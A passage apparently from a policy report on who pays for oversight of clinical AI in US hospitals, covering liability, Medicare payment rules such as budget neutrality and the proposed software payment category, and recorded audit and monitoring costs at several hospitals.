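Too little oversight money can also keep useful tools out of hospitals. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that some hospitals, particularly rural ones, may lack the staff for governance and ongoing measurement, and that many of them have not deployed AI as a result. The White House attributes slow adoption in sectors such as health care partly to a lack of clear governance and risk standards. More money for oversight might bring tools into use sooner in those places.

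### Who pays when a tool fails

An organisation that pays for its own mistakes has a reason to prevent them even if no rule requires it. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference that health care providers in most US states are liable if a patient comes to harm while they are using an AI tool (Tanner 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, a doctor who negligently follows a flawed recommendation from an AI tool can face a malpractice suit, and so can the hospital that employs the doctor.

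Developers may be liable too, but there are few precedents. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, lists defective design, inadequate testing and failure to warn users as possible grounds. A contract can block such a claim. In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

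Public agencies often have some legal immunity from claims for damages. A Michigan case is a partial exception, although it involved an older automated system rather than a modern AI tool. The state's unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's supreme court let claimants seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state then settled for $20 million, seven years after the claimants first sued. With a delay that long, a manager setting this year's budget has little reason to worry about damages.

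The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants to change who pays when clinical AI harms patients. Its framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that it also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle who covers whose losses. According to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the AMA reasons that doctors can't control much of how others develop and deploy AI. In November 2026 it called for laws to protect doctors who use a tool as intended. It also wants any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires a particular product to be liable for that product's errors. Such laws would give hospitals more reason to fund checks on the tools they impose, though doctors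 might have less reason to question the output.

Liability already makes hospitals cautious. Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them, and said health systems were "deeply concerned" about using agents where the risks are high. But a hospital can respond to legal risk by declining the tool, buying insurance or negotiating a better contract, none of which funds monitoring.

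Liability may even discourage human review. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* adds that courts may come to find doctors negligent for ignoring an accurate tool. A hospital could then pay a doctor to check every output and get mostly agreement.

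The sums also look too small to make a hospital count all the harm. Mello and colleagues estimated that hospitals bear 22% of the cost of injuries in ordinary care. If that share holds here, bad publicity and other private losses would have to cost hospitals about three and a half times what the injuries already cost them to bring θ up to 1.

Concern for their reputation probably gives hospitals some reason to pay for oversight. A hospital whose chatbot gives dangerous advice may lose patients and staff. But this concern works best against failures that outsiders can see and trace. A patient whom a sepsis model fails to flag will rarely hear about the model, and a hospital that fears bad publicity may prefer not to look for such failures.

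Failed pilots are a better incentive because the organisation bears nearly all of the cost. It has good reason to test whether staff will use a tool and whether the tool saves money, as the Southeast Asian hospital did before retiring its chatbot. Such tests don't necessarily protect patients, since a tool can save money and please its users while missing people who are seriously ill.

The American Hospital Association told the White House science office that hospitals "continually assess" all the AI models they use. If they do, these incentives are working well. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the national sample cited by Conteh and colleagues, in which many hospitals didn't monitor their tools after launch.

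### Cheaper checks

AI can do part of the checking, so the same oversight budget should buy more checking over time. In the sampling scheme for clinical notes, software could compare each statement with the record and leave only the doubtful ones for a person to check.

In the allocation model, a lower price per check doesn't justify spending a smaller share of the budget on oversight. If each check costs p dollars, m dollars buy m/p checks, and ln(m/p) = ln(m) − ln(p). The manager can't change ln(p), so the best split stays the same and the hospital gets more checks. The best share does fall when each tool needs a minimum amount of oversight. If the minimum for each of the small hospital's five tools dropped from $30,000 to $10,000, the hospital should cut oversight spending from $200,000 to $120,000 and spend the difference on tools. Falling prices therefore best support the view that budgets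 are sufficient when fixed costs are the main problem.

However, a cheap automated reviewer can miss errors and make a tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose 3% of sampled statements are wrong, and the hospital pauses the tool if the reported error rate reaches 2%. If the reviewer misses half of the errors, it reports 1.5% and the tool stays in use. To discover the problem, the hospital has to pay a person to recheck part of the sample. AI is also making it cheaper to produce notes, messages and scan reports, so there may be more to check for each dollar of deployment spending.

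### What would separate the two views

Both views fit the same spending figures, so the most useful evidence is the return on an extra dollar of oversight. Suppose an outside funder gives $50,000 to a hospital that spends 5.9% of its $2 million on oversight. In the model, if a is 5, the money does 0.84 times as much good in oversight as in deployment. If a is 20, it does 3.4 times as much. A funder could look for this difference by randomly choosing which tools get extra monitoring, counting the faults staff find and fix, and estimating the harm those faults would have done. It should also count good tools that staff withdraw by mistake.

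Records of rejected and delayed tools would also help show whether a hospital has too much oversight or too little. A hospital is probably too strict if the tools its committee turned down usually did well at similar hospitals, and too lax if it often has to withdraw tools it launched quickly. It could also do too much of one kind of oversight and too little of another, for example by producing documents that nobody reads while neglecting to recheck its sepsis model.

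Changes in the law offer another test, because they change how much of the harm an organisation bears but not how much a check can prevent. Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability for AI. If hospitals there cut their monitoring once developers bear part of the cost, then they had been doing some of it because they were liable. If another state made hospitals bear more of the harm, they would probably add monitoring. If the added monitoring found many serious faults, that would suggest the hospitals had been doing too little before, whereas finding almost none would suggest they had been doing enough.

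## The case that payment rules decide which oversight gets done

The third position is that the size of the oversight budget matters less than the rules about what earns money. A hospital funds the checks it can bill for, capitalise or show to an inspector, and staff do the rest in unrecorded time. Two hospitals could spend the same share of their AI budgets on oversight and get very different checks, and a bigger budget would mostly buy more of the checks the rules already favour.

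Payment rules affect oversight most directly through billing. Medicare pays a fee when a radiologist reads a scan, and the reading includes judging anything an AI tool has marked on the image, but nobody pays a fee when an analyst compares the tool's last thousand results with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

US accounting rules generally let an organisation capitalise the cost of testing new software before launch, which means recording it as part of an asset and spreading it over the years the asset lasts. Training and routine maintenance count as expenses in the year they occur. Validation can therefore be paid for from a project's capital, while monitoring has to compete with wages and supplies for the operating budget.

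An inspector can make a hospital carry out a check that earns nothing, if failing the inspection costs enough. All of this fits into one condition. A hospital will fund a task that costs c dollars if

θh + r + e > vc

where h is the harm the task prevents, θ is the share of that harm the hospital counts, r is what somebody pays the hospital for doing the task, e is the loss it expects to avoid by satisfying an inspector, and v is the value of a dollar spent elsewhere. Suppose that θ is 0.25, v is 1 and each task costs $50,000. An inspector who looks for a task has a 10% chance of catching a hospital that skips it, which would cost the hospital $300,000, so e is $30,000.

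| Task | Harm prevented | Harm the hospital counts | Payment | Inspection loss avoided | Total return | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing flagged cases for a fee | $40,000 | $10,000 | $45,000 | $0 | $55,000 | Yes |
| Monitoring an X-ray tool | $120,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $30,000 | No |
| Monitoring the X-ray tool when an inspector looks for it | $120,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $60,000 | Yes |

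Without an inspector, the hospital funds a review that prevents harm worth less than the review costs, and skips monitoring that would prevent harm worth more than twice its cost. Its accounts show $50,000 of oversight either way.

### How Medicare sets a doctor's fee

Medicare is a good test of this position because its rules are public, detailed and important to developers. In *CMS Proposes Payment Frameworks for "Software as a Medical Service"* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Medicare payment often determines whether clinical software succeeds.

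The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, doesn't price a doctor's service directly in dollars. It gives each service a number of relative value units (RVUs), which are points for three things: the doctor's work, the practice's expenses, and the cost of liability insurance. It then multiplies the points by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. Leaving out adjustments for local costs, the formula is

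payment = (work RVUs + practice expense RVUs + liability RVUs) × conversion factor

*Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) gives Medicare's 2026 conversion factor, the amount it pays per point, as $33.5675 for doctors in certain alternative payment schemes and $33.4009 for everyone else. *Medicare finalizes physician pay cut for 2027* (Halleman, 2026) reports that rates for most doctors will fall by 2.3% in 2027, which brings the lower figure to about $32.63. At the lower rate, a visit worth 2.6 points (1.3 for work, 1.2 for expenses and 0.1 for insurance) would pay $86.84 in 2026 and $84.84 in 2027.

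Budget neutrality is not the main reason for that fall. When CMS proposed somewhat smaller cuts in July 2026, Medical Economics' *Physician Fee Schedule 2027* (2026) attributed them to the end of a 2.5% increase that Congress had granted for 2026 only.

### Why a new payment lowers the others

The law requires CMS to offset changes to the RVUs that would move total spending by more than $20 million in a year, which it usually does by changing the conversion factor. That threshold is about 0.02% of a $90 billion pool. It applies to all of a year's changes together, so a new code that cost only $15 million would not be exempt if other changes had already used up the allowance.

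Suppose CMS creates a payment for an AI service that adds $900 million to a $90 billion pool. To bring spending back to $90 billion, it has to multiply every payment by 90/90.9, a cut of about 1%. The conversion factor falls from $32.63 to $32.31. (Offsetting only the part above $20 million gives the same answer to the nearest cent.) A doctor who earns $300,000 a year from Medicare and never uses the AI service loses nearly $3,000.

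The cut is smaller if the new service replaces an old one. If the AI service replaced $600 million of existing work, CMS would have to offset only $300 million, and the conversion factor would be $32.52. Offsets can also raise the factor. The American College of Cardiology attributes part of the 2026 increase to policy changes that reduced payment for many services.

Budget neutrality makes a new payment for oversight politically hard to win. The doctors who would receive the payment have to persuade CMS that it is worth cutting every other doctor's fees, and many of those doctors don't use AI tools. A family doctor has little reason to support a fee for monitoring a radiology department's software, however useful the monitoring is.

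### The dispute over G2211

CMS must set the offset before anyone bills for the new service, so the cut depends on a forecast. In 2024 it began paying for G2211, an add-on of about $16 to an office visit for the extra work of caring for a patient long term. CMS assumed doctors would add the code to 38% of office visits at first. That assumption accounted for most of a budget-neutrality cut of about 2.2%.

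A temporary increase from Congress was running out at the same time, and the conversion factor fell 3.4%, from $33.89 to $32.74, before Congress reversed part of the cut that March. The AMA later argued from billing data that doctors had used G2211 at about 11% of visits, and that CMS had taken about $1 billion too much out of the pool. If use at 38% of visits justified a cut of around 2%, use at 11% would have justified about 0.6%.

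CMS had some reason for its estimate. It had already lowered a much higher forecast, and doctors take time to learn a new code. A forecast that was too low would have left Medicare paying out more than the law intended. But CMS doesn't normally correct the factor when a forecast is wrong, so the error stays in later years' rates. A House bill introduced in 2023 would have required corrections and raised the trigger from $20 million to $53 million. In July 2026, CMS proposed turning G2211 into a percentage increase in the visit fee, according to Medical Economics.

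A code for AI monitoring would be at least as hard to forecast, since nobody knows how many hospitals would bill for it. If CMS expected most hospitals to use the code and few did, it would cut doctors' payments to pay for monitoring that never happened.

### Why AI software fits the fee schedule badly

AI software often reduces or replaces a doctor's interpretation, but the doctor's work is the largest factor in setting payment under the fee schedule. Wilson Sonsini points out that a fully autonomous service could involve almost no work by a doctor and so earn very little, even if it was clinically valuable.

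That leaves practice expense, which covers what a practice spends on things other than the doctor. CMS divides it into direct costs, such as the nurse's time, supplies and equipment that one service uses, and indirect costs, such as rent and administration. It allocates indirect costs by formula. Its 2027 proposal would base that allocation on both the doctor's work and clinical labour, according to the American Medical Association's *AMA 2027 MPFS Proposed Rule Summary* (2026). A practice would receive little overhead money for a service that needs little of either, though the software may need a lot of supervision from people who never see the patient. The formula also relies largely on surveys of practice costs from the late 2000s, before services of this kind existed.

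The best-known attempt to fit AI into this system concerns CPT 92229, the billing code for software that examines photographs of the retina for disease without a doctor reading them. (CPT, or Current Procedural Terminology, is the AMA's list of codes for medical services.) A committee of doctors that advises CMS on values recommended counting a $25 fee for each use of the software as a direct cost. CMS refused, as it generally has with per-use software fees, and for 2021 it let the regional contractors that process Medicare claims set the price. For 2022 it set a national price by copying the value of code 92325, which covers modifying a contact lens.

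The copied price gave the clinic some money, but nobody had worked out what running the software safely would cost. If a clinic receives $45 a scan and pays the vendor $25, then on 5,000 scans a year it has $100,000 left for the camera, the staff who take the photographs and any checking. A $30,000 validation of the software on its own patients would have to come out of that $100,000.

Payment per use also gives the clinic a reason not to look for faults. If the check shows that the software misses disease in the clinic's patients and the clinic stops using it, the clinic loses the income as well as the $30,000. A clinic with a fixed annual payment would at least save the vendor's fee. Fee-for-service payment generally rewards the volume of visits and procedures. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) argues that fee-for-service holds back valuable clinical AI and raises costs where providers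 adopt it.

### Add-on payments for hospital inpatients

Medicare pays hospitals a single amount for each inpatient stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and how ill they are. A hospital that buys an AI tool normally gets no extra payment. It keeps any savings the tool produces and bears the cost of running and monitoring it, so it has good reason to check whether the tool saves money.

Some new technologies qualify for a temporary add-on payment. The hospital receives 65% of the technology's cost or 65% of the amount by which the whole stay costs more than the standard payment, whichever is lower. If an AI tool that flags urgent findings on scans cost $212 a case, the hospital could receive at most about $138. It would receive $65 if the stay cost $100 more than the standard payment, and nothing if the stay cost less than the standard payment.

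The Medicare Modernization Act of 2003 forbids CMS to reduce other inpatient payments to pay for these add-ons, so they bring new money into the system, unlike a new billing code for doctors. But they typically last only two or three years, so, like the pilot grants described earlier, they end while the need for monitoring continues. They also reimburse what the hospital spends on the technology, so an add-on can cover part of the monitoring if the vendor includes it in the price, but not the salary of a hospital analyst who does the same work.

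A recent change to the add-on payments may lead developers to gather more evidence before launch. CMS is abolishing an alternative route to the add-ons, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026). Under that route, some technologies in a special FDA approval pathway had to show only that they were costly, without proving that they were new and substantially improved care. Developers that want the add-on will now have to prove those things too, which gives them a financial reason to run better studies. But a study in other hospitals still can't show whether the tool will work on a hospital's own patients, or keep working after a software update.

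### Software as a Medical Service

Medicare sorts hospital outpatient services into groups with similar clinical features and costs, called Ambulatory Payment Classifications, and pays one rate for each group. In July 2026, CMS proposed a separate category, Software as a Medical Service (SaMS), for software that supports clinical decisions by analysing data with an algorithm.

Auble (2026), writing for Reed Smith, reports that CMS would label 36 billing codes as SaMS and move 21 of them from their ordinary clinical groups into "New Technology" groups, at roughly their 2026 rates. Other SaMS codes already in New Technology groups would stay there. A new claim marker, O1, would let CMS pay for the software separately and track its use. Worried about abuse, CMS also asked whether it should instead pay less when several software services appear on the same claim.

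The policy would not move the codes for software that Medicare pays for separately only under some conditions, because CMS feared that moving them could disrupt patients' access. Software that gets no separate payment would still get none. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on Medicare payment, called the plan a "structured holding pen" because CMS had concluded that its ordinary groups didn't suit software but hadn't decided what should replace them.

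Under the proposal, ten more codes would move from the laboratory fee schedule to the outpatient system. They cover algorithms that reanalyse existing results, such as genetic data or digital images of tissue. Becker's, a trade publisher, noted in *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* that the outpatient system applies budget-neutrality adjustments and the laboratory schedule does not. The algorithms would therefore begin to compete with other outpatient services for a limited pool of money. Patients could also start to owe part of the cost.

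CMS issued its final rules for 2027 in early November 2026. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that one of them recognised software as a medical service for payment purposes. The final codes and rates for this new category could differ from July's. Officials were still deciding how to value some AI services and were asking the industry for advice.

The fee schedule for doctors changed less. In July, CMS proposed adopting the new term there and leaving regional contractors to price certain algorithms, and it asked whether it should pay for software the same way in every setting. It also proposed a credit for clinicians who use AI, as part of a scheme that adjusts their pay for quality. When it announced the final rule, CMS emphasised prevention, primary care and an end to duplicate billing. The rule adds two codes for discussing a patient's wishes for future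 care, national payment for health coaching, and separate billing for the time clinicians spend on patients with adverse effects from vaccines. CMS can evidently create a payment when it wants clinicians to do a particular task.

### No code for monitoring a tool

No Medicare code appears to pay a hospital for monitoring an AI tool. Wilson Sonsini observes that each of the 36 proposed codes describes a defined clinical service, such as analysing retinal images for one disease or estimating fracture risk from a particular scan. How payment should cover the costs of validating, monitoring and governing AI was still an open question in August and September 2026, while CMS was taking comments on its proposals. *When AI Becomes Part of Medicine* (2026), by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, lists it among the questions clinicians should respond to.

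The gap exists because Medicare, with some exceptions for prevention, pays only for services that are reasonable and necessary to diagnose or treat a particular patient. An analyst who discovers that a sepsis model has deteriorated may protect hundreds of patients, but the hospital cannot bill that work to any one patient's claim.

Medicare pays for remote patient monitoring, in which a device sends a patient's blood pressure or other readings to a clinician, but this is different from monitoring an algorithm. CMS had planned to stop paying for remote patient monitoring when third parties supply it. After protests from the virtual care industry, it delayed the change until 2029, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*. The episode suggests that billable work survives partly because the companies that earn money from it will defend it, while unpaid checks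 on algorithms have no comparable industry to defend them.

Radiology has a closer precedent. Code 76145 pays for a medical physicist to evaluate a patient's radiation dose when it exceeds the hospital's threshold for review. CMS proposed a hospital outpatient rate of $435.61 for 2027, according to the American College of Radiology's *CY2027 HOPPS Proposed Rule ACR Detailed Summary*. Medicare can therefore pay for a safety check, as long as it concerns one patient and something has triggered it.

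A similar code for AI could pay for investigations of cases in which a tool may have harmed a patient. At $435.61 a case, a hospital would need 115 investigations a year to cover a $50,000 analyst. The hospital would earn more from a tool that failed often than from one that seldom did, and it would earn nothing for monitoring that prevented failures. A flat annual payment would avoid that problem but would be further from how Medicare normally pays.

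Cost alone doesn't explain the lack of a payment for monitoring. Medicare's outpatient rules affect about 3,500 hospitals, according to CMS's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026). Paying each of them $50,000 a year for monitoring would cost $175 million. Offsetting that across a $90 billion pool would cut other payments by about 0.2%, or 16 cents for the visit that pays $84.84. The harder problems are deciding what counts as adequate monitoring and making sure hospitals do it.

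CMS also seems wary of heavy reporting requirements. One of its officials said at an industry event that the agency didn't want to build "a whole quality industrial complex around reporting", according to Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*. She wanted only the reporting needed to show that the technology worked and did no harm. That aim is reasonable, but somebody would still have to pay for the measurements.

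The agency's roadmap for clinical AI, published in November 2026, instead proposes paying for results in areas such as chronic disease management, prevention and screening, and allowing AI more autonomy where the evidence supports it, according to Bettelheim. If a hospital or company earns money only when patients' blood pressure improves, a tool that stops working costs it income, and monitoring starts to pay for itself. But the incentive covers only the results that Medicare measures, so staff may neglect harms that those measures miss, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

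### How much the payment rules explain

There is some evidence that payment affects which AI tools hospitals choose. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank cited by Bettelheim, found that Medicare's narrow payment policies had limited the adoption of some promising tools and led health systems to favour AI for administrative tasks, where the financial benefits are more reliable. Payment could plausibly affect oversight too, but this evidence is about tools rather than the checks on them.

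Other evidence suggests that billing isn't the whole explanation. More than half of the hospitals in the national sample cited by Conteh and colleagues monitored their AI tools without a billing code to pay for it. In England, many trusts in the chest diagnostics programme struggled to monitor their tools, even though NHS England had made its funding conditional on data. A missing code can't explain this, because English hospitals don't bill for individual checks.

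A new billing code for monitoring would provide a much better test. If CMS introduced one without changing total spending and hospitals began to monitor more, the payment rule would have caused the increase. If hospitals only billed for monitoring they were already doing, Medicare would have moved money without buying more oversight. CMS could tell these cases apart only if it recorded how much hospitals monitored before the code began.

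### The reply that overhead already covers quality work

A defender of the present system would answer that Medicare already pays for monitoring through its ordinary rates. Hospitals don't bill separately for cleaning operating theatres, controlling infections or maintaining scanners, because the payment for each stay or visit includes a contribution towards those costs. Medicare also requires participating hospitals to run a programme to assess and improve quality. On this argument, checking an AI tool is one more part of running a hospital properly, and a special fee would mean paying for it twice.

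Clinical laboratories support the argument. Federal rules require them to check their instruments regularly and submit to inspections, and they cover the cost from what they earn on each test. They don't need a billing code for quality control because skipping it would risk their certificates and, with them, their Medicare income. In the condition at the start of this section, r is zero but e is large.

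AI tools often lack that second incentive. CMS moved the ten algorithms out of the laboratory schedule because analysing results that a laboratory has already produced doesn't require a certified laboratory. That may be the right way to classify software, but it also means a company could sell such an analysis without passing the inspections that make laboratories pay for quality control, unless some other rule requires similar checks.

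The overhead reply shows that hospitals receive money they could spend on monitoring, but not that they have a reason to spend it that way. A hospital gets the same payment for a scan whether or not anyone has rechecked the tool that helped read it, so every dollar it saves on checking can go to something else.

Payment rates would not necessarily rise if hospitals did more monitoring. RVUs measure what a service costs relative to others, so if monitoring added 2% to the cost of every service, RVUs would stay the same, and budget neutrality would keep total payment unchanged. Only services whose costs rose faster than average would be paid more, and that money would come from payments for the rest.

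Some overhead payments are also shrinking. Starting in 2026, CMS halved part of the indirect practice expense that it pays doctors for services in hospitals and other facilities, according to the American Society of Hematology. CMS reasoned that fewer doctors now work in private practice, so fewer of those who treat patients in a hospital also have to maintain a separate office. Hospitals are paid separately, so the change doesn't directly cut their money for monitoring. But a doctors' group that helps check a hospital's AI tools now has less overhead income to cover the time.

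### Who pays for each task

The table shows how these rules apply to a US hospital treating Medicare patients. "Separate payment" means a fee the hospital or doctor receives for doing that task.

| Oversight task | Separate Medicare payment? | Who bears the cost | What else may prompt the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation by the developer | No, but an inpatient add-on may cover part of it through the tool's price | The vendor at first, then its customers | FDA review, or a claim for an add-on |
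| Validation on the hospital's own patients | No | The hospital, sometimes from capital | A launch committee |
| Monitoring after launch | No | The hospital's operating budget, or the vendor if the contract says so | Payment tied to results, or fear of lawsuits |
| Audit | No | The hospital | An accreditor, insurer or regulator |
| Human review of a scan or test | Usually, within the doctor's fee for interpreting it | Medicare and the patient | Professional duty and malpractice law |
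| Human review of an AI-drafted note | No, beyond the fee for the visit | The doctor, in unrecorded time | The need to sign the note |
| Documentation | No | The hospital and the vendor | Inspections and contracts |
| Incident response | No, although the patient's further treatment may be billable | The hospital and the vendor | Complaints, lawsuits and reporting duties |

Medicare pays most reliably for a doctor to interpret one patient's scan or test, so the rules favour human review even where monitoring the software would catch more errors. The fee doesn't rise if the doctor spends longer questioning the AI's output, and a doctor who accepts it quickly can interpret more scans in a day. If software becomes good enough to work without the doctor, the fee for interpretation will be hard to justify. Medicare could then spend part of the saving on monitoring, which would matter more once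 nobody was reading each scan, but under the present rules budget neutrality would spread any saving on doctors' fees across every other service in the schedule.

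## Hospitals: what oversight costs and what is spent on it

Hospitals pay for most AI oversight out of general funds because Medicare has no fee for monitoring a tool. Few hospitals publish what oversight costs. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) reviewed 275 studies of medical AI. Although its selection rules favoured economic studies, it found only four formal economic evaluations and little about the monitoring of tools after launch. Most of the costs researchers have recorded come from large academic hospitals.

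### What one audit costs

The most detailed figures come from Stanford, where Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) logged the hours staff spent testing two models for *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*. Both models estimate a patient's risk of dying within about a year, so that doctors can discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes in time. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, built one of them, and Stanford built the other. The team tested Epic's model in primary care and both models in inpatient oncology and general hospital medicine.

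The oversight work took 145 hours in primary care, 88 in oncology and 111 in hospital medicine, or 344 hours in all. KFF Health News reported 115 hours for two models, but that is the average per setting.

The team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year (two years in primary care), because waiting to see which patients died would have delayed the audit by a year or more. Answering took the doctors about seven hours per setting. Where the team had to send out requests, that took 24 hours, and organising a gift of chocolates for the doctors took another 24. Data analysis took 48 hours.

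Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take 75 hours per setting, because 40 of the original 115 hours went on writing and revising code and slides. The analysis would probably also be quicker today, because AI coding tools have improved greatly since 2022. The tools would do less to shorten the eight to ten months that the audits took from start to finish, since the team spent much of that time waiting for replies and doing other work.

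Suppose an analyst costs $150,000 a year with benefits and has 1,725 working hours left after holidays, sick leave and training. Each hour then costs about $87. At that rate, the average audit costs $10,000 and a repeat audit about $6,500.

The audit found that Stanford's model flagged 89% of the oncology patients whose death within a year would not have surprised their doctors, while Epic's flagged 27%. Stanford's model also raised more false alarms, flagging 43% of the other patients, compared with 9% for Epic's.

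But $10,000 doesn't cover repairing a faulty model or checking it again later. More hours of analysis couldn't have answered every question either, because some ethnic groups included fewer than ten patients, too few to show whether the models worked worse for them. Eight of the ten clinicians and managers who answered a survey named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits. Stanford also had data scientists on its staff, and a hospital without any would have to hire them or pay a consultant.

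### The team of ten and the doctors' minutes

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee needed ten people to introduce an ambient scribe, a tool that records a visit and drafts the doctor's note. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) lists the team: the chief medical information officer, a project manager, two analysts, three people who help clinicians with the records system, a trainer, a data developer and a clinical informatics fellow.

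Most of those jobs involve deployment rather than oversight. Vanderbilt relied on its existing help desk and incident reports to watch for problems. In the first three months of 2025, the help desk received 34 requests about the scribe, mostly about access, set-up and training, and staff identified no safety events. This is weak evidence that the notes were accurate, because nobody measured their quality objectively and a doctor who corrects a wrong sentence has little reason to file a report. In a survey of users with a 22% response rate, 79% of respondents said their notes had improved and 9% said they had got worse. Some described frequent and substantial edits.

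Wright and colleagues give no hours or dollar costs for the ten-person team. Oversight accounts for far less than the team's full cost, but it probably accounts for a small part.

The time doctors spend checking notes probably costs much more. Vanderbilt has about 3.2 million patient visits a year, and by late March its clinicians were using the scribe for 20.1% of visit notes. At that rate, they would use it for about 643,000 notes a year. If checking a note takes one minute and a doctor's time is worth $150 an hour, the checking takes 10,700 hours a year, as much as six full-time posts, and costs $1.6 million. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the same product costs $0.25 a session where Microsoft charges by use. A minute of checking, at $2.50, would cost ten times as much as the draft.

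The scribe may still be worth using, since Vanderbilt's survey respondents estimated that it saved them an average of six minutes a visit, presumably after accounting for time spent on corrections. But a hospital could spend heavily on this kind of human review without any of that spending appearing in its oversight budget.

Wang and Wang found few measurements of this work in their 12 groups of deployments. Researchers described some monitoring or maintenance in five of the groups but had not measured or costed it in the other seven. The best economic figures came from three Taiwanese hospitals where AI drafted nurses' handover notes and nurses had to inspect, correct and confirm each draft. The researchers estimated that the tool saved 474 to 981 hours a month and cost $1,871 to $2,464 a month to run, but they did not count the hours as cash savings because nobody's pay had fallen.

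Other demands on staff time depended on how a hospital had set up its tool. In England, doctors whose scribe was not connected to the records system copied the notes across by hand. Some also changed how they spoke to patients so that the software would pick up their reasoning. Connecting the scribe removed the copying, but staff had to build and test templates. At the Southeast Asian hospital, departments updated the chatbot's content on top of their usual work.

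Wang and Wang could not establish what this work typically costs or whether it outweighs the time that the tools save. They also could not establish how many hospitals have such work, because they selected their 12 deployments partly on whether somebody had described work after launch. Most of the evidence is recent and from large hospitals. The review supports the argument that AI budgets leave out some oversight, but without figures in hours or dollars it can't show that the omitted oversight is large enough to make up for a small budget.

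### Why the percentage depends on the price of the tools

Oversight's share of AI spending would be hard to interpret even if a hospital knew exactly what it spent on oversight, because the price of AI varies so much. Burns, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle*, estimated what the University of Michigan's health system would pay if it replaced its own billing models with commercial language models. At August 2025 prices, the fees would come to $4.6 million a year for one OpenAI model and $115,000 a year for a smaller one at bulk rates.

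If the health system also paid an analyst $150,000 a year to check the billing codes, oversight would take 3% of the total with the expensive model and 57% with the cheap one, even though the analyst did the same work. The share could therefore fall because a hospital bought more expensive software, or rise because its supplier cut prices.

The figures that Natarajan and colleagues cite for $200,000 servers and $100,000 salaries also come from Burns and colleagues. They are general figures for what a hospital might pay to build and host its own language model, not recorded costs of the Michigan project, and they mainly cover deployment.

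The project tested whether GPT-4 and the hospital's own models could tell if a billing code applied, using about 2,000 notes for each of two conditions. The hospital's models were right in about 95% of cases, while GPT-4 was right in 89% for kidney disease and 75% for heart failure. The team chose GPT-4 because it was the most powerful GPT model at the time. OpenAI has since released much stronger ones, so the result is a poor guide to current models. But a hospital that switched without such a test could have paid more for a worse tool. The study gives no cost for the test.

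### What hospital leaders say they spend

The survey medians that HIT Consultant reported come from Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025), a press release about a survey of 182 hospital leaders. It gives the share of 2026 budgets they devote to AI governance and safety, and the proportion who were highly confident they could give a regulator or insurer a complete, auditable explanation of their AI within 30 days.

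| Respondents | Number | Median share | Middle half of answers | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hospitals (1–2 facilities) | 74 | 2.3% | 1.0–4.0% | 15% |
| Community systems (3–9 facilities) | 71 | 4.5% | 2.5–6.5% | 21% |
| Large systems (10 or more, or academic) | 37 | 6.8% | 4.5–9.0% | 34% |
| All | 182 | 4.2% | 2.0–6.8% | 22% |

The shares are percentages of the combined budget for IT and for quality and safety, not of AI spending. If AI, including its oversight, takes 15% of that combined budget at a large system and 5% at a small hospital, then the large system's 6.8% is 45% of its AI budget and the small hospital's 2.3% is 46%. The fixed-cost argument predicts that small hospitals put a smaller share of their AI budgets into oversight, but these figures don't show that they do. Small hospitals may only have less AI. The medians also don't fit the allocation model,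 where m/F is a share of the AI budget alone.

Secondary accounts make it less clear which budget is the denominator. Advisory Board's *More hospitals are adopting AI. But do they have a governance strategy?* describes it as "IT quality or safety budgets", which could mean a much smaller total.

Black Book doesn't explain how it chose the 182 leaders, how many it invited or how it worded the questions. It cites a 95% confidence level, but that means little unless the sample was random. Even if it was, the 34% for large systems would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The 34% also doesn't match a whole number of the 37 people in that group, because 12 would be 32% and 13 would be 35%. Perhaps some of them skipped the question, or Black Book weighted the answers.

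Black Book Research is a commercial research and advisory firm, and its release promotes its own guide to AI governance. Its founder predicts that moving two or three percentage points of budget to governance "could drastically improve readiness", but a single survey can't show that. Advisory Board also repeats Black Book's claim that health systems with an AI governance council are twice as likely to get a return on their investment within 12 months, but this may be because well-run hospitals are more likely to have both.

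The survey is some evidence that hospital leaders doubt their own records, but not all the problems they reported come from a shortage of money. Asked about barriers to an audit, 41% cited missing explanatory documents from vendors, and a larger budget would not by itself make a vendor hand over its test results. Unclear ownership within the hospital was also slowing progress, according to 33%.

### How many hospitals check their tools

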